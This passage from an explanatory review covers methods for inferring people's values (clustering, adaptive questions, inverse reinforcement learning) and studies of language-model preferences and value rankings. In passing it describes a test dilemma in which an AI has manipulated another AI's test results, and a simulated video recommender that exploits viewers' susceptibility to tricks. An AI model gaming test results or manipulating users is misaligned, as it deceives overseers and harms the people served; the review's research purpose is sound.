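Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge the result by two measures. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their assigned value system reproduces, averaged over everyone. Conciseness measures how different the value systems are. It is the share of comparisons in which two value systems lead to different choices, calculated for the most similar pair. If two groups' value systems always lead to the same choices, conciseness is 0. Adding groups tends to raise representativeness and lower conciseness, so the algorithm looks for a high ratio of conciseness to 1 − representativeness.

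They tested the method on 388 Swiss train travellers, who each made nine choices between two routes. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. A single value system reproduced 80.7% of the choices, two reproduced 81.5% and three reproduced 84.5%. With three groups, the averages over ten runs were:

| Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Travellers | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|
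| (0.02, 0.05, 0.92) | 262 | 86.5% |
| (0.70, 0.04, 0.26) | 88 | 79.7% |
| (0.05, 0.89, 0.06) | 38 | 81.6% |

Conciseness was 0.429, so even the two most similar value systems disagreed on about 43% of the comparisons.

The groups also differed in plausible ways by trip purpose, which the algorithm had no information about. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that put time first, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were almost twice as common in the group that put cost first.

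The case for three groups is weaker than it appears from the table. Three value systems reproduced 3.8 percentage points more of the choices than one did, or about one more choice for every three people. Part of that gain would appear even if everyone had the same values, because the algorithm gives each person whichever of the three value systems fits best. The ratio favoured two groups, but the researchers preferred three because the gain in representativeness was more noticeable.

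The large weight on comfort is also doubtful. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues counted a route as more comfortable if it had both more frequent trains and fewer changes. When a route was better on only one of these, which happened in 28% of cases, they let the computer score either route as more comfortable. With a single value system, comfort then received practically all the weight, and time and cost received none. They suspect that the computer set these scores to fit the choices people made, so the comfort score may partly reflect other reasons for choosing a route. When they fixed the scores before estimating the weights, a single value system reproduced only 75.0% of the choices.

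Clustering can represent a minority whose values are far from the mean, which shrinkage towards a single mean cannot do well. But it gives everyone in a group the same weights. A traveller who cares equally about time and cost will end up in a group that almost ignores one of them.

### Groups in sequential decisions

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends clustering to sequences of actions. Agents compare pairs of sequences, saying which serves each value better and which they prefer overall. From these answers, the algorithm learns the scores, the groups and a policy for each group. As learning proceeds, the agents compare new sequences that resemble what the groups would do.

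The researchers tested the method on two simulated societies, one of 15 firefighters with five value systems and one of 28 drivers with 14 value systems. The drivers cared about safety, comfort and reaching their destination. On comparisons held back for testing, representativeness was 0.968 for the firefighters and 0.908 for the drivers. The method reproduced nine out of ten of the drivers' preferences even though it found only four to six groups, which meant merging drivers with different priorities.

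The method also needs far too many answers for use with people. Based on the researchers' settings, each simulated firefighter compared about 88,000 pairs of sequences. They acknowledge that real applications will have to use fewer questions.

### Choosing the next question

Better questions can make it possible to ask each person fewer of them. In adaptive questioning, a computer uses a person's answers so far to pick their next comparison. This differs from the method in the Dutch energy study, which tried to choose which people to ask.

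Suppose a researcher considers four sets of weights on efficiency and sustainability equally likely: (1, 3), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1). There is then a 50% chance that the driver gives efficiency the larger weight. The computer can ask about routes 1 and 2, or about two longer routes, where the faster one leads by 2 on efficiency and the cleaner one leads by 3 on sustainability. For each question, it uses the logit model to work out how likely each answer is under each set of weights:

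| Weights | Picks route 1 over route 2 | Picks the faster long route |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 11% | 0.1% |
| (1, 1) | 38% | 27% |
| (2, 1) | 45% | 73% |
| (3, 1) | 52% | 95% |

If the driver picks route 1, the chance that efficiency has the larger weight rises from 50% to 67%. If the driver picks route 2, it falls to 40%. The question about the longer routes is much more informative, because the chance rises to 86% if the driver picks the faster route and falls to 15% if the driver picks the cleaner one.

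Researchers often measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 2 bits for four equally likely candidates. On average, the question about routes 1 and 2 would reduce it by 0.09 bits and the question about the longer routes by 0.51 bits, so the computer asks about the longer routes. If the driver picks the faster one, (2, 1) and (3, 1) become the leading candidates, and the next question should distinguish between them.

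Some methods use the answers to rule out weights. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), for example, assumes that people never make errors. Ruling out weights narrows the possibilities quickly, but one careless answer can permanently exclude the true weights. If a method assigns probabilities to the weights instead, a careless answer makes the true weights less likely, and later answers can correct the mistake.

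### How much adaptive questions help

Comparing every pair of 15 options takes 105 judgements. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) describes a method that updates the ranking after every answer and stops when more answers would add little. In simulations, stopping early substantially reduced the number of judgements, provided the underlying model was reasonably well calibrated. Choosing questions adaptively helped most when there were many options and few questions.

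*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) used an adaptive method to estimate people's attitudes to risk and delay. In simulations, the method was about twice as accurate as established ones. If that means half the error, established methods would need about four times as many questions to achieve the same improvement. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, the adaptive method was also faster, and its estimates were more stable over time.

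Adaptive questions have also worked for a moral problem. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) asked online workers how to allocate scarce resources among COVID-19 patients. Adaptive questions led 21% more workers to a policy they preferred than random questions did.

### When the model is wrong

The computer uses its model of the person to estimate how informative a question would be. If the model is wrong, the computer may keep choosing questions whose answers cannot reveal the error.

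Suppose a driver gives efficiency three times the weight of sustainability on long trips, but weights them equally on short ones. The model uses the same weights for every trip. Long trips offer larger differences in time and fuel, so the computer selects mostly questions about those. Its estimate soon gets close to (3, 1), which fits the driver's answers well but is wrong for short trips. Random questions would have included short trips, and the researcher could have noticed that the model predicted those answers badly.

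*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and Broomell, 2022) shows that this kind of sampling can bias estimates, and that the bias grows as the model gets worse. The bias is smaller for models that assume more noise. This problem is realistic for moral judgements. For example, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) models the Moral Machine data using separate weights for combinations such as old people crossing illegally, which a simple sum of features leaves out.

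Keswani and colleagues simulated people who answered up to 50 questions, chosen either at random or by one of two adaptive methods. When the simulated people used if-then rules that a weighted sum could not represent, adaptive questions were at most marginally better than random ones. When the simulated people changed their priorities completely after 20 or 30 questions and the options had ten features, adaptive questions did no better than random ones after the change, and sometimes did worse.

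Noise mattered less if it affected only people's answers, in which case the better adaptive method overtook random questions after about 20 comparisons. But if the weights fluctuated from one question to the next, adaptive questions had almost no advantage.

Combining adaptive questions with a hierarchical model can make unusual people's values harder to estimate. If the computer bases its starting estimate on Clara's group, it puts her efficiency weight near 0.5 and asks about trade-offs around that level. Clara keeps choosing the faster route, which shows that her weight is high but not how high. The twelve questions may run out before the computer reaches the trade-offs that would distinguish 0.7 from 0.8. A researcher can reduce this risk by starting with a wider distribution and including a few random questions, which can also test the model's predictions.

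## Separating values from beliefs and mistakes

Every method so far assumes something about how people turn values into actions, for example that they pick the option with the highest total value, apart from random noise. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated values will be wrong. When Ruth drank on Saturday, she may have valued the drink more than her promise, or she may have failed to act on her values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone cannot distinguish between such explanations, however much a researcher observes.

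### One behaviour, many explanations

Let R be a person's reward function and p the decision process that turns it into behaviour, so that her behaviour is π = p(R). The researcher observes π and wants to know R, but doesn't know p either. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any R fits any behaviour, because there is always some p that turns that R into that behaviour. In the extreme case, p ignores R and always produces π.

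At least four explanations fit a driver who takes route 2, the highway, instead of route 1 through the city:

| Weights (efficiency, sustainability) | Decision process | Why the driver takes route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Picks the highest total | −5.4 is higher than −5.6 |
| (−2, −1) | Picks the lowest total | 5.4 is lower than 5.6 |
| (0, 0) | Follows a fixed habit | The habit is to take route 2 |
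| None, but taking route 2 is worth 1 in itself | Picks the highest total | 1 is higher than 0 |

The driver with negative weights wants trips to be slow and wasteful, but always picks the route that least satisfies those preferences. Everything about her driving is consistent with this explanation, absurd as it sounds.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the driver, because faster and cleaner roads would benefit her if her weights are (2, 1) and harm her if they are (−2, −1). Armstrong and Mindermann apply an existing theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

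### Why more situations do not help

When a researcher knows how an agent turns rewards into actions, new roads and new risks can rule out many rewards. They do not help here, because a driver who picks the highest total with weights of (2, 1) and a driver who picks the lowest total with weights of (−2, −1) will make the same choice from any set of roads. For example, if route 3 opens, its total is −5.2 for the first driver, the highest of the three, and 5.2 for the second, the lowest of the three, so both drivers switch to it.

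Choosing route 3 refutes the simple habit of always taking route 2. But the driver may have a more complicated habit of taking route 3 when it is open and route 2 otherwise. Each new situation adds another rule to the habit, while the weights stay the same. A researcher might therefore hope to reject the habit as too complicated.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can compute the habit, instead of listing it, by working out what a driver with weights of (2, 1) would do. It can then set all values to zero. This program is only slightly longer than the one for the original explanation, however many roads there are.

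Given any explanation that fits a person's behaviour, a program needs very little extra code to work out the behaviour from it and then attribute that behaviour to habit or to a desire to do exactly those things. A habit explanation is therefore never much more complex than the simplest one. Reversing the signs of both the values and the decision process also takes very little code, so the reversed explanation is about as complex as the original. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not remove the problem.

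This result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as reversing a sign or finding the best action take little code.

An explanation only slightly more complex than the simplest one may still be much less probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. If the true explanation were the shortest, even a small difference in length could be enough to single it out. The argument against simplicity therefore relies heavily on the further claim that the true explanation is considerably longer than its rivals.

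Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim as a conjecture. A full account of someone's values and mistakes would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for wine, and why the effect is larger for chocolate. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These examples make the conjecture plausible, but proving it would require a precise definition of a reasonable explanation, which nobody has.

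More data would not solve these problems, because the argument already assumes that the researcher knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The argument also allows every possible decision process, so the researcher has to restrict which ones to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary restrictions normative assumptions. These are assumptions about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot establish them. Observations could refute an empirical assumption, in contrast, without the researcher first knowing the person's values.

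### False beliefs

People can also act against their values because they are wrong about the facts. Suppose Hanna has weights of 1 for efficiency and 3 for sustainability, but wrongly believes that the city route burns as little fuel as the highway:

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City route, as Hanna sees it | −1.8 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| City route, in fact | −1.8 | −2.0 | −7.8 |
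| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.7 |

Hanna takes the city route. A researcher who uses the true scores will conclude that she gives efficiency more than 2.7 times the weight of sustainability, when she actually gives it a third of the weight. She looks almost indifferent to sustainability because she thinks she is already driving cleanly.

The researcher could show Hanna the fuel figures and see whether she changes her route. This works because the researcher knows the facts she is mistaken about. In other cases beliefs are harder to check. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob bets with great confidence and Alice calls, so the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from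 his confidence, that he is ahead. These opposite motives lead to the same action.

### When utility depends on the state of the world

Even a perfectly rational agent's beliefs and values can be impossible to separate. Suppose that pollution in the city does serious harm on days with smog and none on clear days. Hanna and her neighbour Viktor have to choose a route before they know which kind of day it will be. The highway takes longer but keeps their exhaust out of the city:

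| | Hanna | Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of smog | 20% | 50% |
| Harm from driving through the city in smog | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of the delay on a smoggy day | 1 | 0.4 |
| Cost of the delay on a clear day | 1 | 1.6 |

Hanna expects the highway to prevent 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of harm, and Viktor expects 0.5 × 4 = 2. Both expect the delay to do 1 unit of harm, which for Viktor is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6. They both take the highway, and if the delay grew, they would stop taking it at the same point. Hanna cares more about pollution in smog, while Viktor thinks smog is more likely.

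In general, the expected utility of an option x is

Σ P(s) u(x, s),

where P(s) is the believed probability of state s and u(x, s) is the utility of x in that state. Only the product of the two enters the sum. A researcher can replace P with any other probabilities Q that rule out the same states, and replace u(x, s) with P(s)u(x, s)/Q(s), without changing a single choice.

Economists often measure beliefs through bets. A researcher could ask whether Hanna would rather have €10 if there is smog, or a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of €10. If she is indifferent, and €10 is worth the same to her on any day, the researcher can correctly infer that she thinks the chance of smog is 20%. But suppose Viktor thinks the chance is 50%, and €10, like time, is worth 0.4 units to him in smog and 1.6 on a clear day. The bet on smog is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to him. €10 is worth 1 unit to him on average,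 so the ticket is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. He is indifferent too, and the researcher would wrongly infer that he thinks the chance of smog is 20%.

Weather forecasts do not distinguish the two people either. If both agree on how reliable a forecast is, it changes their products of probability and value by the same proportions.

Robert Aumann raised this problem in a 1971 letter to Leonard Savage, whose theory derives both probabilities and utilities from choices. In Aumann's example, a man loves his wife, who faces a dangerous operation. He may prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin toss that he considers equally likely to win, because he would not enjoy the money without her. Savage's theory yields unique probabilities because it assumes that a given outcome is equally valuable in every state. Choices between acts cannot justify this assumption, because other probabilities and utilities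 fit the same choices.

A researcher can instead ask Hanna and Viktor how likely they think smog is, or assume that their beliefs match the weather records. That assumption can be tested, but only with evidence about their beliefs that doesn't come from these choices.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The most common reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to assume that people mostly do what serves their values. This rules out the driver who always picks the worst route and the one who acts purely from habit. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) show how much depends on this assumption in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated agents moving around grids towards rewards. Some agents were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. They then trained a neural network to learn both how the agents planned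 and what their rewards were.

When the network was first trained to imitate a rational planner, acting on the goals it inferred earned an average of 86.4% of the possible reward. Without that initial training, the figure was 2.6%, so the network had learned almost nothing about the agent's goals. It was still better at predicting what the rational agent would do on new grids, with an accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 63.6% for the network that had the initial training.

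Near-rationality is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because nobody can measure how well a person pursues her values without knowing what they are. The assumption also fails when mistakes are systematic. If Ruth drank on most nights while wishing she didn't, an observer who modeled departures from her values as occasional noise would infer that she values drinking.

### Modelling known biases

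Researchers can build specific mistakes into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome after a delay d counts 1/(1 + kd) times as much as an immediate one. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person who discounts this way prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person prefers the $110. They will plan to wait for the $110, then abandon the plan and take the $100 when day 30 comes.

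In their example, someone looking for lunch takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. A rational doughnut lover would have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop, so the model infers that either her choices are very noisy or she prefers the café but did not foresee the temptation. Another person reaches the café by a longer route that does not pass the doughnut shop. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. The model assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases.

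Evans and colleagues then gave the model one person's choices at three lunches. She ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The model put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54% said she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is weak evidence that most people would agree.

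The values a model infers depend heavily on which biases it includes and their prior probabilities. When the researchers lowered the prior probability of very noisy choices, the model assigned a higher probability to the walker preferring the café. Studies have found that people reverse their choices as a reward gets closer, but treating the earlier plan as the better guide to a person's values is a normative assumption, because she might simply value doughnuts more when they are near.

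Human judges cannot settle this because they may share the model's normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority.

Assuming the wrong bias when estimating someone's values can be worse than ignoring biases. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. Someone who models her behaviour as hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing at night.

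A bias can make behaviour more informative if the researcher models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent stays away from a dangerous hole whatever its goals are, so its path reveals nothing about them. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing which reward it prefers.

### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

If a researcher knows what someone wants in one task, any failure to get it shows how that person makes mistakes. Suppose a researcher pays Hanna to use as little fuel as possible on a test course, and she wastes fuel by accelerating too hard. The researcher can then allow for this mistake when inferring her values from how she drives to work.

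Shah and colleagues tested the idea with 8,000 simulated examples. The network learned the agents' biases from 7,000 examples with known goals, then inferred the goals in the other 1,000. They compared it with networks that assumed a particular decision process:

| Assumption about the agents | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Rational apart from logit noise | 79.7% |
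| Biases learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |

Learning the biases helped, but the network planned imprecisely. For five biased agents whose choices had no added noise, an exact planning model that ignored their biases earned 87.5% to 98.9% of the possible reward, while the network with learned biases earned 81.0% to 91.8%. But the exact model did very badly on some noisy agents, earning only 8.7% when the agent was rational apart from noise.

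This method relies on two assumptions. The first is that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both tasks, which researchers can test only where they know the goals of both. Shah and colleagues doubt that this holds across very different tasks, because people use different shortcuts in each. The second is that researchers are right about the goals they treat as known. If Hanna is paid to save fuel but also wants to get home early, researchers will mistake her haste for poor driving.

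### Reports as evidence

Asking people what they want runs into the same problem, because speaking is also behaviour. If a driver's decision process always picks the route that serves their values worst, it could also pick the statement that describes those values worst. To learn from what people say, a researcher has to assume that they are usually sincere and know something about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases.

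Still, what people report can reveal errors that their behaviour alone does not. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) discusses a study that compared clicks on links with people's ratings. Some users clicked more because they could not find what they were looking for, so counting clicks as approval would have rewarded a worse website.

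Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a system that recommends videos. A viewer was more likely to finish a video if it matched her tastes or if its tricks, such as cliff-hangers, worked on her. When the system had data on both and picked the video each viewer was most likely to finish, viewers finished about 77% of the videos but were worse off than if they had done something else. When it picked the video that best matched their tastes, they finished only about 46% but were better off. The researchers built this conflict into the simulation, though.

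A researcher can also look at how a person reaches a decision. If Alice were a computer program, the researcher could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But the researcher would have to know what each variable stands for, which is much harder to find out in a human brain.

### Charity

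Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked how anyone could understand a stranger. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter who knows neither a speaker's beliefs nor the meaning of his words has to follow the principle of charity, which means assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. David Lewis, in a 1974 paper with the same title, applied charity to desires as well. Lewis thought the interpreter should attribute to a person the beliefs and desires that make sense of what he does and that he ought to have, given the life he has led, while allowing for understandable errors.

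Charity is a normative assumption, and the methods for estimating value systems already contain a good deal of it. A researcher who uses a fixed list of values, with positive weights that sum to one, excludes by assumption, rather than from the data, a driver who wants to waste fuel, one who values nothing and one who values taking route 2 for its own sake.

But charity helps less in choosing between ordinary explanations. Suppose a driver takes the city route, which has the better first stretch and the worse second one. With weights of (3, 1) and no discounting, this is the right choice for her. With weights of (2, 1) and a discount factor of 0.5, the city route totals −1.7 + 0.5 × (−3.9) = −3.65 and the highway −2.4 + 0.5 × (−3.0) = −3.9, so she also takes the city route. She may care a lot about time, or she may be too impatient to act on her concern for the environment. An environmentalist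 may find impatience the more charitable explanation, while someone who cares little about fuel may see no mistake to explain.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Gorman and Armstrong give examples: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it, and moral values matter more than taste. They think a complete list would be too long to write by hand, and that programmers often add such assumptions without noticing, as when they correct "obvious" errors in data. Agreement makes these assumptions more practical to use, but people who share a bias could agree on the wrong answer.

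### How much a wrong model distorts the estimate

No model of human decisions is exactly right, so researchers need to know how wrong a model can be before it gives bad estimates. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for sequences of actions. If a researcher assumes perfect rationality, any departure from it may distort the estimate. But a model with logit noise still identifies the agent's best policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. That condition fails in the cases that matter most here, when temptation or a false belief makes someone choose the worse option most of the time.

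Recovering how the agent ranks all policies, not just the best ones, requires the logit formula to be correct except for the overall amount of noise. The maximum-entropy model can also recover this ranking when its noise level is wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the true and inferred reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. If the researcher gets the discount factor slightly wrong or makes small mistakes about where actions lead, the distance can be 0.5 or more, at which point the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

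Such large errors are possible because rewards can contain big terms that cancel out at only one discount factor. Suppose a driver always takes the highway, which is worth about 0.1 more to her than the city route at her discount factor of 0.9, but the researcher assumes 0.89. The researcher cannot rule out that she gets an extra 89 for driving to the ramp and loses 100 on the highway, because these terms cancel at 0.89 (89 − 0.89 × 100 = 0). At 0.9, they add up to 89 − 90 = −1, which outweighs the highway's 0.1 advantage, so a driver with those rewards would take the city route.

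These are worst cases, so they do not show how large the error usually is. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that experiments with models from psychology have confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. The same paper cites work showing that a wrong assumption about which options the agent had can be catastrophic. For example, a researcher who didn't know that the highway was closed would wrongly infer that a driver who went through the city preferred that route.

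Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the worst cases. For the driver, known scores restrict the rewards by ruling out offsetting terms such as 89 and −100. If she takes the highway, efficiency has at most 2.37 times the weight of sustainability with a discount factor of 0.9, and at most 2.34 times with 0.89.

A large mistake can still distort the estimated weights. If the driver with weights of (2, 1) and a discount factor of 0.5 takes the city route, a researcher who assumes she does not discount will conclude that efficiency has more than 2.67 times the weight of sustainability. The restriction also helps only if the list of values is complete.

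## Estimating the values of language models

A language model can fill in a questionnaire, choose between two options and give reasons, so researchers have studied language models with many of the methods they use on people. When they say that a model prefers x to y, they usually mean only that it picks x more often. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), for example, uses the word descriptively and takes no position on whether models have experiences. Researchers disagree about whether a model's choices are coherent enough to count as a value system.

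### From questionnaires to forced choices

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Wasson and colleagues write that researchers first estimated the values of language models with tests designed for people, such as political compass tests, moral foundations questionnaires, opinion surveys and personality inventories. They put each item into a prompt and asked for a number or a letter. The results shifted with the language of the prompt, the response format, the order of the questions and the answer options. The paper cites a study by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), which corrected for the order and labels of the answers and found that the models' responses were then uniformly distributed, as if chosen at random.

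Many researchers therefore switched to forced choices between two options. This removes the rating scale, but the order of the options can still affect the choice, and the format produces an answer even when the model has no preference.

### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied forced choices to 18 open-source and five proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and estimated a utility for each:

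1. The prompt presents two outcomes, labelled A and B, asks which the model would prefer, and allows only the letter as an answer.
2. The researchers ask the same question several times, usually ten, then swap the two outcomes and ask again. The share of all answers that favour x is the estimated probability of choosing x.
3. A computer fits a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².
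4. The computer selects new pairs whose means are close or whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons, and repeats the process. Asking about all 124,750 pairs would be expensive.

In the fitted model, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 73% of the time. As in the logit model, the units of utility are arbitrary.

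The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. For the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found preference cycles in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

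These choices clearly have structure, but anything that reproduces common opinion would also rank most pairs of outcomes consistently, since the list includes an asteroid impact, a gift of $10 and a gift of $500,000. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger because their training data overlap. They call the utilities a value system, although utilities only rank outcomes and don't show how much weight the model gives to values such as fairness or safety.

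They also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. The activations therefore contain enough information to work out the utilities, but the model may not use this information to choose. For example, the model has to represent a described asteroid impact somewhere, and a probe could learn from the model's choices that impacts rank low.

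### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results of the study are exchange rates. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. They then calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan.

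This exchange rate is hard to interpret without the slope a. If both countries have the same slope, the rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. A difference of 2.3 with a slope of 1 gives a rate of ten to one, and so does a difference of 0.23 with a slope of 0.1. With variances of 0.5, a model choosing between one life in each country would save the Japanese life 99% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a strong bias, or from a weak bias in a model whose preferences depend little on the number of lives.

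*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a way to check how closely a model's choices follow such quantities. It builds 146 ladders from the outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues. Each ladder has seven versions of one outcome, each slightly better than the last. A model with coherent preferences should pick the higher step.

### Ranking values from dilemmas

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, estimate a ranking of values more directly. They condensed the principles published by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI into 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to turn short questions about risky behaviour into detailed dilemmas, and selected 3,000 of them. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would stop trials that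 are helping terminally ill patients.

Each dilemma has two possible actions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values that support each one. If a model reports the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings and rank the values by rating. The Elo system comes from chess and uses the logit formula on a different scale.

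Of the more than 20 models tested, all the leading ones ranked privacy first or second. Creativity, adaptability and learning were consistently near the bottom. Care was among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Letting three reasoning models reason for longer before answering made little difference to their rankings.

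The list of values behind each action is the grounding function, so errors in it carry over into the ranking. Two human annotators checked 150 dilemmas and gave the listed values an average of 4.25 out of 5 for how well they supported the action. This suggests that the listed values are reasonable, but others may be missing. Values that often support the same action are also hard to separate. If the action that protects privacy is usually the more cautious one, a model trained to be cautious will appear to put privacy first.

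### What models say and what they choose

Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, using 1,200 questions such as "Which is more important to uphold". Both models ranked privacy 14th in their answers, although it came first in their choices. The rank correlation between the stated and chosen rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, chance could easily explain a correlation weaker than about 0.5 in either direction, so the two rankings appear unrelated rather than opposed.

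The choices were also more consistent than the direct answers. On a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rankings scored 0.762 across five kinds of dilemma, but 0.550 across five wordings of the direct question. The difference for GPT-4o was smaller (0.692 compared with 0.629).

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses economists' terms for this comparison, calling a model's answers to general questions stated preferences and its decisions in concrete scenarios revealed preferences. An economist would call both stated preferences, because nothing happens as a result of the model's decisions in these scenarios. The paper therefore compares answers to abstract questions with answers to detailed ones, rather than what a model says with what it does.

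The size of the gap also depends on which answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and sometimes let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When they allowed these neutral answers only in the direct questions, the correlation rose for many models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they also allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

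Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings, which helps to explain both results. In the direct questions, this removes comparisons that a forced choice would have decided on weak grounds. Even the most decisive model gave neutral answers to 48% of these questions, and a forced-choice study would have recorded a preference for all of them. In the dilemmas, some models gave neutral answers almost every time, which left too few choices to rank 16 values.

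Putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas didn't reliably narrow the gap, and it made the correlation worse for the Claude models.

### Do the choices fit any order?

Any set of choices yields Elo ratings or utilities, so Wasson and colleagues tested whether models' moral choices fit an order at all. The models had to say which of two violations was morally worse. Each was described in one sentence and broke one of seven moral principles. In one, a woman throws her cat across the room (physical care), and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty).

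The six blocks of descriptions, from most to least severe, each contained 21 pairs. Every pair appeared in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 for the five models: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Because the answer had to be "1" or "2", Wasson and colleagues could read the probability of each choice from a single query instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

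Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single order that the model followed at least half the time on every pair. In eight of these, the model followed the order at least 90% of the time, and six of the eight came from GPT-5.2. Nine of DeepSeek's 12 sets fitted a single order, but none did so decisively. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of orders, and some of these may also be among the 36 that fitted a single order.

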